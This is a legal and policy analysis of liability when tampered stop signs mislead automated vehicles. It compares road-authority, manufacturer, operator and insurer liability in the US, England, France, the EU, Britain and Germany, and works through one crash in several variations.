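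Authorities can reply, in part, that the decision whether to adopt codes or fleet reports is protected. *Gonzalez* supports this, because Texas was immune for not opening a hotline. But if Texas had opened one and a caller had reported the missing signs that Sunday morning, the state would have had actual notice five hours before the crash. The immunity covers the choice to set up a system, and the authority then has to run it competently. An authority that adopts codes or fleet reports should therefore record its reasons and pay for the staff to respond before it accepts the first report.

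### England and France

English law protects authorities more than Californian law does when a sign is hidden or defaced. Section 41 of the Highways Act 1980 requires a highway authority to maintain its roads, and section 58 gives it a defence if it can show that it took reasonable care. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a driver was severely injured when she braked hard near the top of a hill and skidded into a bus. She argued that the council should have painted "SLOW" on the road, where an earlier marking had disappeared. The House of Lords held that the duty to maintain a road does not include providing such signs or markings. A claim over a stolen or stickered stop sign would probably face the same obstacle.

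An English authority can still be liable for a danger that it creates. In *Bird v Pearce* (1979), a council resurfaced a road, covering the white lines that showed who had priority at a junction, and did not replace them. The Court of Appeal held the council liable. A council that published a wrong speed limit in England's digital register might be in a similar position, because it would have introduced the error itself. If someone else put a sticker on the council's sign, the case would be closer to *Gorringe*, because the council would not have created the danger.

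In France, a road is a public work, and claims about its upkeep go to the administrative courts. A road user has to prove the injury and its link to the road. The authority then has to prove that it maintained the road and its signs normally. If vandals removed a stop sign shortly before a crash, the authority can show that it had no time to discover and replace it. Without inspection records, it may be unable to prove when the sign was last in place, though stored images from passing vehicles could provide that evidence.

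If only machines misread a sign, a French court would have to decide whether normal maintenance includes keeping signs readable by software. The authority could argue that no French or European rule sets such a standard, and that it kept the sign readable for people.

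## When the manufacturer, operator or insurer is liable

An injured person who cannot collect from the tamperer or the road authority will usually seek compensation from the vehicle's manufacturer, operator or insurer. In the United States, the person must prove that the product was defective or that the company was careless. In Britain and Germany, the vehicle's insurer may have to pay first and dispute fault later.

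### The design-defect claim

A design defect is a fault in a product's plan, so every unit has it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) set out Florida's two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. Other states use one test or a mixture of both.

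Consumer expectations help a claimant most when nobody is driving. A robotaxi passenger who can read a stop sign through the window expects the car to stop, even if someone has stuck something on the sign. The owner of a car that only displays the speed limit has no reason to expect it to brake.

The risk-utility test starts with whether the risk was foreseeable, which is the easy part for a claimant to prove. Researchers showed in 2017 that stickers can fool sign classifiers, and NHTSA's non-binding *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) includes road sign modification among the sensor risks that manufacturers should consider. A carmaker can reply that most published patterns failed on the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested. That is a good argument that the risk is small, but not that it was unforeseeable.

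The alternative design could be a map check, in which the car stops if either its camera or its map shows a stop sign. Tesla already uses map data in its stop sign feature, so a claimant suing another carmaker could cite it as evidence that the idea is practical. In the earlier example of 10,000 registered stop signs, a map check would catch all 294 signs the camera misses and cause about 200 needless stops, a good trade on most streets. None of those misses involves tampering, so the claimant can justify the map check by the branches, dirt and glare that hide signs every day, without having to show that stickers are common.

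The carmaker can argue that maps cost money, omit some signs and lag behind changes. Florida law requires only a reasonably safe design, not the safest one possible.

Better training against stickers is another alternative design, but its benefit in a particular crash is harder to prove. In the printed-patch test on a speed limit sign, better training removed six of the ten errors. Under Florida law, a claimant loses if the chance that the defect caused the injury is no better than even. Six in ten would just meet that standard, but 16 readings by research models are weak evidence about a production car. With a map check, the claimant need only show that the map would have listed the sign and that the car had time to stop, not why the camera failed.

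Florida judges a design by the state of the art when the manufacturer made the product. That rule works less well for a car whose software changes every few weeks. If a car left the factory in 2021 and misread a sign while running 2026 software, the claimant will argue that 2026 knowledge applies, and the carmaker will cite the statute's phrase "time of manufacture". The claimant's reading seems fairer, since the company chose to release the newer software, but the statute does not clearly support it.

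### When a crime does not break the chain

The carmaker will also argue that a criminal caused the crash. An intervening act by a third person can end a defendant's liability, but a foreseeable one usually does not. Under Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, even a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of such an act is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless.

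Two older cases suggest how courts might treat manufacturers when a tampered sign misleads an automated vehicle. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a woman died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. A federal court in New York ruled for the manufacturer without a trial because the package already had several tamper-resistant features and the law did not require a tamper-proof one. In *d'Hedouville v. Pioneer Hotel* (1977), a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against Monsanto, which had made the fiber in a hotel's carpet, over a fatal fire attributed to arson. The arson did not prevent liability because a carpet that spreads fire too readily is dangerous however the fire starts.

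A stickered stop sign looks more like the hotel fire, because the tamperer never touches the car, and a car that misses a stop sign is dangerous whether a sticker or a branch hid it. But the Tylenol case would help a carmaker that had taken reasonable precautions. If its cars checked a map and it had trained its software against the published attacks, a new pattern that defeated both should not make the design defective. A carmaker that had done neither would have a much weaker defense.

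Even if the crime does not end the carmaker's liability, it may reduce what the carmaker owes. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the fault, so a carmaker 30% at fault for a $1 million injury would owe $300,000. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court did not let a store and its landlord reduce their shares by blaming a gunman who had shot a customer in the parking lot. A carmaker might have the same trouble blaming a deliberate attacker, though it could probably still assign a share to a careless prankster. It would then owe more when the tampering was deliberate than when it was careless.

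### What *Benavides* decided

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. He had set the cruise control to 45 mph but was pressing the accelerator, and the car was going about 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

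In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The claimants mainly argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to ensure they paid attention. They cited General Motors' Super Cruise, which worked only on approved roads, as an alternative design.

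Nobody had tampered with the stop sign. One of the claimants' experts testified that video from the car showed it had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and Angulo, but neither warned McGee in time nor stopped. The dispute was less about sign recognition than about what a car should do when it has read the road correctly but its driver is careless. Judge Beth Bloom held that an injury can have several proximate causes, as long as each is substantial, but she was considering McGee's negligence and not a stranger's crime, such as tampering with a sign.

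The case does show that a jury may hold a carmaker partly liable even when a driver has ignored a stop sign in plain view. Marquette University Law School notes that in most states a driver found 67% at fault would have collected nothing. That rule did not affect Benavides and Angulo, because they were bystanders. Someone on the cross street who was hit by a car that missed a tampered sign would be in the same position.

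One verdict does not establish a trend. According to an earlier Marquette University Law School post, the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. In September 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash into a parked fire truck before it reached a jury (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Settlements leave no ruling for later courts to follow.

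The *Benavides* verdict may not last either. Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On July 9, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce them to a little under $130 million. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

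The effect of any reversal on claims over tampered signs would depend on the court's reasons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, argues that no carmaker should be liable for omitting features that were not customary in 2019. It adds that such features have drawbacks. For example, automatic braking for hazards outside the lane would make cars brake needlessly more often. A carmaker could use both arguments to defend not checking signs against a map, because most brands with sign recognition seem to rely on the camera alone. If the Eleventh Circuit accepted the argument about custom, a claim over the missing map check would become much harder to win in Florida, but the claim would be unaffected if the court only cut the punitive damages.

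### Putting an attack in front of a jury

Florida requires expert testimony to prove a design defect. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in January that a federal court in New York had also required it in a case about complex vehicle software. A woman blamed a crash on her Tesla's touchscreen but offered no expert, and she lost without a trial. A claimant whose only evidence is a photograph of a stickered stop sign would probably also lose without a trial.

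An expert's experiments also have to resemble the crash. Tesla's expert in *Benavides* tested three other carmakers' cars to show that none could have avoided the collision. Judge Bloom excluded the first set of tests, in which cars approached a target from behind, in daylight, at 25 mph. In the real crash, the Tesla hit the side of a vehicle at night, at more than twice that speed. She allowed tests at about 60 mph in the dark, although they differed from the crash in smaller ways.

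Published attacks can be hard to use as evidence. The rooftop tests took place at 5 mph in bright sun, so a court might exclude them as a recreation of a crash at 40 mph at dusk. A claimant would do better to have an expert run the car's software on the images the car recorded, or drive the same model of car past the same sign at the same speed. Both depend on evidence that the carmaker holds. At the *Benavides* trial, there were suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data that its cars would otherwise keep. An injured person's lawyer should therefore write to the company within days, asking it to preserve the images and the software version.

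A claimant may also have an argument that does not involve the sign. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi predict that juries will often blame automated vehicles for collisions the vehicles did not start, because their sensors give them more chances to avoid a crash than a human driver has. They expect total crashes to fall while the manufacturers' share of liability rises. A robotaxi that missed a stickered stop sign might still have detected the car on the cross street with lidar, and its maker would have to explain why the vehicle did not brake.

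### The company that runs the vehicle

A robotaxi operator may be a different company from the manufacturer, and the claim against it is usually for negligence. Its duty continues after the car is built, because it decides which streets to serve, receives the vehicles' reports and can route them around a suspect junction. If its records showed that its cars had missed the same stop sign 40 times in a week, and it kept sending them there, the claimant would not need to prove a defect in the software. Fleet data can also give a road authority notice of the problem, but the operator has notice earlier.

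Operators may also owe their passengers more than ordinary care. In California, a company that carries people for payment must use "the utmost care and diligence" for their safety, and this rule may cover robotaxi services because they closely resemble taxi companies. In *The Emerging Intersection of Products Liability, Cybersecurity, and Autonomous Vehicles*, Duplechin proposes a similar standard for the manufacturer's cybersecurity when a car has no manual controls, since the passenger can do nothing to avoid a crash. The proposal concerns hacking over a network, but a passenger in such a car is equally unable to avoid a crash caused by a stickered sign.

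In most of the United States, an operator's insurer pays only if the operator is liable, so the victim still has to prove liability first.

### Do the safety rules cover altered signs?

No US safety standard tests whether a car can read a sign. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed changing its brake standard to allow cars without pedals. According to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), the agency said that the standard does not address whether a vehicle brakes appropriately in a given driving scenario. A car can therefore meet the standard and still fail to stop at a stop sign.

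On June 24, 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules, announced that it had approved a global technical regulation on automated driving. A parallel UN regulation is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, including the EU's members, Japan and the United Kingdom. Both require the manufacturer to run an audited safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the automated driving system is safe enough, judged against a competent and careful human driver.

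The UN texts do not appear to contain a specific requirement about altered signs, so any duty has to come from the general ones. A careful driver stops at a stop sign with a few strips of tape on it, so a vehicle that does not stop fails the benchmark. But an approval authority will check for this only if it thinks to ask. The US delegation supported the regulation, but as Covington points out, it will have no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA does its own rulemaking.

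Cybersecurity rules do not clearly cover altered road signs. UN Regulation No. 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, requires manufacturers to assess the risks from a list of threats and from "any other relevant risk". The list includes forged V2X messages and manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, for which it gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A sticker that changes what a camera reports is arguably the same kind of manipulation, but the regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting electrical and electronic components, and a sign is neither. Adding altered signs to the list by name would be a simple way to remove the doubt.

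Congress is considering a similar approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill, would require a safety case for each automated driving system, which would have to be able to comply with state and local traffic law. The system's cybersecurity plan would cover attacks, intrusions and false control commands. A sticker on a sign is hard to describe as any of these, so a manufacturer could write a complete plan without mentioning stickers. The requirement to obey traffic law would cover a missed stop sign, but not the tampering that caused the system to miss it.

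### What compliance proves

Under section 30103(e) of title 49 of the US Code, complying with a federal vehicle safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims. Compliance can still be evidence of care. Florida law presumes that a product is not defective if it met government safety rules designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. That presumption gives manufacturers little help when a tampered sign causes a crash, because no federal rule is designed to prevent vehicles from misreading signs.

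Compliance with standards matters more for punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeal court rejected a claim for them, partly because Autopilot met industry and regulatory standards and Tesla had warned drivers against misuse. The Chamber's brief relies heavily on that decision.

Several proposals in Congress would give compliance more weight:

- An amendment to a House transportation bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026), would change "does not exempt" to "exempts" in section 30103(e), for claims that a vehicle should have exceeded a federal standard.
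- The U.S. Senate's *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on August 6, has the same aim.
- The SELF DRIVE Act would override some state rules on automated vehicles, but compliance with it would not erase common-law liability, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

A House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act on February 10, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported. None of the three proposals appears to have become law.

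The first two would be unclear about tampered signs. If there is no federal standard on reading signs, a claimant can argue that a map check does not "exceed" anything, while the carmaker can argue that any feature beyond the federal list does. If courts accepted the carmaker's reading, injured people would lose the claim even though the federal government has set no minimum for reading signs.

A safety case would be useful evidence for either side. If the manufacturer considered altered signs, tested for them and recorded a good reason for accepting the remaining risk, a jury would see a careful company. If the safety case omitted altered signs, a hazard that NHTSA named in 2022, the claimant's expert would start with that omission.

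### The European Union's new product rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 changes product liability claims for products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Cars sold earlier stay under the 1985 directive, although a software update that substantially modifies a car may bring it under the new rules. Member states must implement the directive in national law.

The new directive makes software a product in its own right, so a claimant can sue the developer of the sign-recognition software as well as the carmaker. It also covers digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, such as the supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A map feed that shows where a car must stop would probably be covered.

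A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, foreseeable use and the product's ability to learn after sale. The general test applies whether or not stickers count as a cybersecurity matter, and it is much like the American consumer expectations test.

The tamperer's crime helps the manufacturer much less in the EU than it would in the United States. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. The 1985 directive contains the same rule, but the recitals (explanatory introduction) of the new directive apply it to a third party who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. For example, a carmaker found 30% responsible for €1 million in damage would have to pay the full amount and then try to recover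 the other 70% from whoever else was at fault. The claimant still has to show a defect, so the rule does not help if the court finds that no reasonable software could have read the sign.

Proof is easier too. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the car's images and test records. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions. These rules put the risk of missing data on the company that held it, rather than on the victim as in Florida.

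Manufacturers keep a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defense. The relevant time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, for example through updates, a point that Florida's statute leaves open. A company that learns in 2028 that a published adversarial patch misleads its 2027 cars cannot rely on what it knew in 2027, and it may be liable for failing to release an update that would fix them.

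### Paying the victim first

Even with presumptions, a product claim can take years. Britain and Germany have schemes that pay some victims without one.

In Great Britain, section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove a defect or anyone's fault. The insurer is liable even if the vehicle only partly caused the accident, so a sticker on a road sign should not defeat the claim. After paying, the insurer can claim against anyone who would have been liable to the victim, including the tamperer, the manufacturer and perhaps the road authority. It can also recover from an owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

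The scheme covers only vehicles the government has approved as self-driving, so it would not have helped in a case like *Benavides*. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up the approval process, which the government plans to have fully in place in the second half of 2027. The Act also aims for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard close to the UN's.

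Germany's scheme is older and broader. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle, meaning the person or company that runs it and bears its costs, is liable for injuries that arise from its operation, regardless of fault or the level of automation. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The limit for deaths and injuries in one accident is €5 million, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm.

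The keeper avoids liability only in a case of force majeure. German courts limit this to outside events so unusual that nobody could foresee them or prevent them with reasonable effort, and that a keeper does not have to expect from time to time. Acts by third parties can qualify. A stickered or stolen stop sign probably would not, because people damage signs every day and vehicles have to cope with that. A coordinated attack that altered hundreds of signs overnight would be more likely to qualify, although it would also leave the most victims in need of compensation.

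| Scheme | Who pays the victim | What the victim must prove | Effect of the tamperer's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| US design-defect claim, as in Florida | Manufacturer | Defect and causation, with an expert | May end the claim or reduce the payment |
| EU directive | Manufacturer or software developer | Defect and causation, with help from presumptions | No reduction if the product was defective |
| Great Britain, 2018 Act | Insurer | That an approved vehicle driving itself at least partly caused the accident | None for the victim |
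| Germany, section 7 | Keeper or the keeper's insurer | That the injury arose from the vehicle's operation | None, unless it was force majeure |

Under the insurance schemes, the manufacturer's incentive to fix its software depends on the insurers. An insurer that pays £50,000 for a crash will not sue if proving that a patch fooled the software would cost £200,000, and the manufacturer will not hear about the crash. A large fleet's insurer sees many crashes and can raise the premium or demand a map check, but the insurers of privately owned cars each see only a few. Regulators could close that gap by requiring insurers to report every claim in which a vehicle misread a sign.

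## One crash worked through

Suppose a driverless taxi reaches a junction where someone has put black and white stickers on the stop sign. People can still read the sign, but the taxi's software misses it. The taxi drives on and injures a cyclist who had the right of way, and her damages come to 1 million in local currency. The same company built and runs the taxi. The stickers have been up for two days, nobody has reported them, and the sign is too new to be on the company's map. The police never find whoever put the stickers there.

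### Rules for dividing the loss

Under joint and several liability, each party liable for an injury owes the victim the whole amount. The cyclist could collect everything from the company, which would then bear the tamperer's share. In other US states, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the fault, and the victim goes without the rest.

Texas mixes the two. Under chapter 33 of its *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a defendant pays only its own share unless that share is above 50%, when it owes the full amount. A company 50% at fault for this crash would owe $500,000, and one 51% at fault would owe $1 million.

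A Texas jury can assign part of the fault to a criminal whom nobody has identified. The company has to allege the crime within 60 days of filing its first answer to the lawsuit, show a reasonable probability that the act was criminal, and give every identifying characteristic it knows. The court then calls the unknown person "John Doe". Carroll's *Designating an Unknown Person as a Responsible Third Party* describes a 2024 case in which the Dallas Court of Appeals rejected such a designation because the defendants had alleged neither a crime nor any identifying characteristics, and refused to let them add these later. John Doe pays nothing, so unless a defendant is more than half at fault, the cyclist's compensation is reduced by John Doe's percentage.

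Contribution is the right of a defendant who has paid more than its share to recover the excess from others who are liable. In Texas, a defendant has no such right against anyone who has settled. A city could therefore settle with the cyclist for a small sum and leave the company to cover the rest. Section 101.023 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code also caps what a city owes one injured person at $250,000.

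Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the tamperer's act does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes. The directive applies to products sold or first used after December 8, 2026, according to a correction published in May 2026. It lets a company that has paid compensation recover money from other liable businesses in the supply chain, but any claim against a city or a tamperer depends on national law.

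In Great Britain, the insurer pays first under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. It then has two years from settling the cyclist's claim to sue anyone else who was liable to her, as James Goudkamp explains in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*. Here the manufacturer is also the insurer's customer, so the insurer may be suing over a loss it has agreed to cover.

The British scheme may soon apply to real taxis. Applications for a pilot opened on May 22, 2026, and passengers may be able to book rides by the end of the year, according to the UK government's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026). The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires operators to have insurance that covers the insurer's liability under the 2018 Act.

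### Changing one fact at a time

The table is an inference that uses invented percentages, and a real jury could choose others. It assumes that a court finds the taxi's design defective, that the cyclist did nothing wrong, and that the joint-liability state caps claims against cities as Texas does. The amounts for that state are what each party pays after contribution.

| Version | Possible fault | Joint-liability state | Texas | EU | Great Britain |
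|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts | Company 40%, tamperer 60% | Company: $1 million | Company: $400,000; cyclist goes without $600,000 | Company: €1 million | Insurer: £1 million |
| Someone reported the stickers three weeks earlier | Company 30%, city 30%, tamperer 40% | Company: $750,000; city: $250,000 | Company: $300,000; city: $250,000; cyclist goes without $450,000 | Company: €1 million, with a possible claim against the city | Insurer: £1 million |
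| Infrared light instead of stickers | Company 50%, tamperer 50%, if the company can prove the attack | Company: $1 million | Company: $500,000 with proof, $1 million without | Company: €1 million | Insurer: £1 million |
| The map listed the sign | Company 70%, tamperer 30% | Company: $1 million | Company: $1 million | Company: €1 million | Insurer: £1 million |
| The sign's code had failed | Company 35%, city 25%, tamperer 40% | Company: $750,000; city: $250,000 | Company: $350,000; city: $250,000; cyclist goes without $400,000 | Company: €1 million, perhaps shared with the code's maker | Insurer: £1 million |
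| A human was supervising | Driver 65%, company 15%, tamperer 20% | Driver and company together: $1 million | Driver: up to $1 million; company: up to $150,000 | Driver's insurer, or the company if the system was defective | Driver's insurer: £1 million, if the driver was negligent |

A report gives the city notice, but its wording matters. "Stickers on the stop sign" might not tell anyone that vehicles are missing the sign, while an alert from the taxi company would. Three weeks also looks slow if the city usually acts faster. According to the court's opinion in *Bradley Dragoo v. City of Fort Worth, Texas* (2021), Fort Worth replaced a knocked-down sign two days after receiving a report. In Britain, the council would probably owe nothing, because English courts have read the duty to maintain roads narrowly. The insurer could then claim only against the manufacturer.

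If the attacker used infrared light, the city is probably not liable, because an inspector would have seen a clean sign. The company would have to prove that there was an attack. Without a camera image showing the light on the sign, the jury would have no evidence against John Doe, and the crash would look like an ordinary software failure. Even with the image, the company would have to show that shining the light was probably a crime. Sign laws may not cover it, so the company might have to rely on a more general offense, such as recklessly endangering people. If the company left out an infrared filter that would have blocked the light, a jury could easily put the company's share of the fault above half.

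Suppose the company's map was correct and the car drove on anyway. The tamperer's part in the crash then looks smaller and the company's looks larger. In this example, the company's higher share also takes it past the Texas threshold, and it pays $600,000 more than on the original facts. The jury might also want to award punitive damages. Section 41.005 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code generally bars punitive damages against a defendant for someone else's crime, but the cyclist could argue that they would punish the company's own decision to ignore its map.

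Suppose the infrared code had stopped working two months before the crash and the city knew. The cyclist would have to prove that a working code would have stopped the taxi. In Texas, the failure is arguably a "malfunction" of the sign, which the city must correct within a reasonable time after notice. If the film failed because of a manufacturing fault, its maker might also be liable in the EU, since the directive covers goods even after they are attached to a structure.

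**The human supervisor.** A driver using a Level 2 system should have seen the stop sign and braked. If the driver has $300,000 of insurance and no other money, a Texas cyclist would collect that plus the company's $150,000, for a total of $450,000. In the joint-liability state, the company would have to pay the remaining $700,000. In Britain, the 2018 Act does not apply to a vehicle that a person has to monitor, so the cyclist would have to prove that the driver was negligent. That should be easy with a legible sign. Goudkamp points out a harder case, in which the system fails so suddenly that even an attentive driver cannot prevent the crash. The victim then has no claim under the Act or against the driver, and would have to sue the manufacturer.

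### The records that decide it

The cyclist holds almost none of the evidence that separates these versions.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle logs | Company | Whether the software detected the sign, what the map listed, and whether a human had to supervise |
| Stored images | Company, and any other fleet that passed the sign | Stickers or a stain of light, and when they first appeared |
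| Complaint and inspection records | City | When the city learned of the stickers or the failed code, and what it did |
| Register history | Whoever publishes the rule register | Which rule it listed at the moment of the crash, and whether anyone had marked the sign as suspect |
| The stickers | The city's crew or the police | Whether someone had computed the pattern, and perhaps who handled it |

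Marchant and Bazzi expect that an automated vehicle that broke a traffic rule will be presumed defective, and that its sensors will usually leave a clear record of the crash. They also warn that the exact software flaw may be hard to find. In this crash, the sensor record would probably show that the taxi ran the stop sign, but not whether the stickers were the reason.

The company's interest in keeping its records depends on what they contain. In Texas, an image of infrared light on the sign could save it $500,000, while a log showing that its map listed the sign could cost it $600,000. A rule on preserving evidence should therefore require the company to keep all images and logs from a set period before any serious crash.

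The cyclist might also learn about the stickers too late to claim against the city. A Texas city is entitled to notice of a claim within six months of the incident, unless it already knows that someone was hurt. She could miss that deadline if the company did not hand over its images until month eight.

The EU's disclosure rules apply to the defendant in a product claim, so they would cover the taxi company's logs but probably not the complaint records of a city the cyclist had not sued. Goudkamp notes that Britain's 2018 Act has no rules on which data a vehicle must keep or who may see them. The pilot guidance fills part of this gap by requiring operators to report serious events within 24 hours of learning of them, give government agencies all relevant data, and keep maintenance records for at least 15 months. The cyclist has no right to see any of this information, though she needs it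 less than the insurer, which must pay her without proof of a defect but cannot recover from the manufacturer without showing why the taxi failed to stop.

### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

A principle in the economics of law, usually credited to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, puts liability on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The tamperer could have prevented this crash at no cost, but a person who is never found has little reason to worry about damages.

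The principle gives clear answers in most versions of the crash. If someone has reported the stickers, the city can remove them in one visit. If the map lists the sign, the company can protect every junction it serves with one software change. It can also fit an infrared filter, which a city cannot do. The human supervisor only has to press the brake. Current rules do not always match these answers. In Europe, the manufacturer or insurer pays first even if a city left reported stickers up for three weeks, and in Britain it probably cannot recover the money from the council.

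The principle is harder to apply when both the company and the city must act to prevent a crash. Suppose, again with invented figures, that crashes like this one cost $500,000 a year in a city. For $100,000 a year, the company could report every sign its taxis misread, and the city could pay a crew another $100,000 a year to respond within a day. Neither step would prevent any crashes without the other.

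| Who bears the cost of crashes | Company's yearly loss | City's yearly loss | What each side would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company bears all of it | $500,000 | $0 | The city has no reason to act, but the company could pay for both steps and still save $300,000 |
| Company and city bear half each | $250,000 | $250,000 | Each saves $150,000 if both act, but wastes $100,000 if it acts alone |
| Company bears 40%, and victims go without the rest | $200,000 | $0 | Both steps cost $200,000, so the company gains nothing by paying for them |

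If the company and the city split the loss, each may reasonably wait for the other to act first, as seems to have happened with coded signs, even though the split looks fair. Assigning 60% of the fault to an absent criminal is worse for prevention, because it moves the loss to cyclists, who can't report misread signs or repair them. Making the company fully liable works best in this example, but only if it can make a deal with the city.

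That result depends on the numbers. If the city could prevent the same crashes on its own for $20,000 by answering residents' reports, holding the city liable would make more sense. A liable company might still pay the city to do the work, but it would have to know about the $20,000 option.

### A contract or a shared fund

A fleet company and a city could agree by contract that the company will report misread signs within a day and keep the images, and that the city will send a crew within a fixed time. The company would pay for the extra staff. They could also agree on who bears the loss if a crash happens anyway. For example, the company might cover any claim against the city that arises in the first three days after a report, and the city would bear its own share from then on. The company's promise would be an indemnity, and in Texas a contractual indemnity prevails over chapter 33's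 rules on dividing fault.

In Europe, such a contract cannot reduce what the cyclist receives. The EU directive and the British Act both prevent companies and insurers from limiting their liability to her by contract. Britain allows narrow exceptions when an insured person tampers with the vehicle's software or neglects its updates. The contract determines only who bears the cost after she has been paid.

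A British council has some bargaining power. Under the permit scheme described in the UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. That authority has six weeks to decide, and no reply counts as consent, so it has to negotiate before the formal request arrives. The authority responsible for the roads only has a right to be consulted. If it is a different council, the two would have to agree on what to ask for. A city would have less bargaining power in a US state that does not let cities refuse robotaxis.

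Contracts also leave some fleets out. If a crew removes stickers after one company reports them, that company's competitors benefit without paying. A city could offer every operator the same terms and charge by distance driven, but an operator with few taxis there might still refuse. Wyatt notes that Volvo, Mercedes-Benz and Google have said they would accept liability for crashes caused by their self-driving technology. Such a promise would help the cyclist be compensated, but the sign would still need cleaning.

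A shared fund is better suited to compensation. Fleets would pay into it, and it would cover what victims could not collect because the tamperer was unknown. British motorists already fund a similar scheme, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. The EU directive lets member states use a compensation scheme, preferably one not publicly funded, when nobody can be held liable under the directive or the liable companies are insolvent. Goudkamp criticizes the British government for giving too little thought to a state-run fund, or to paying for compensation through taxes on owning, selling or importing automated vehicles.

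The fund would be cheap if such crashes are rare. On the original facts, a Texas cyclist does not recover $600,000. Covering one such crash a year would cost about $134 per vehicle in a fleet of 4,488, apparently the size of Waymo's. But if every fleet paid the same rate, a company that ignored its own map would pay no more than one that checked it. The rate should therefore rise with the number of signs a fleet misses, and the fund should be able to sue a city that left reported stickers in place.

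A contract seems the better first step, because it can prevent the crash and needs no new law. In states that divide fault, a small fund would still be worth having for victims whose attacker is never found. Victims would have little need for the fund where the company or its insurer already pays in full.
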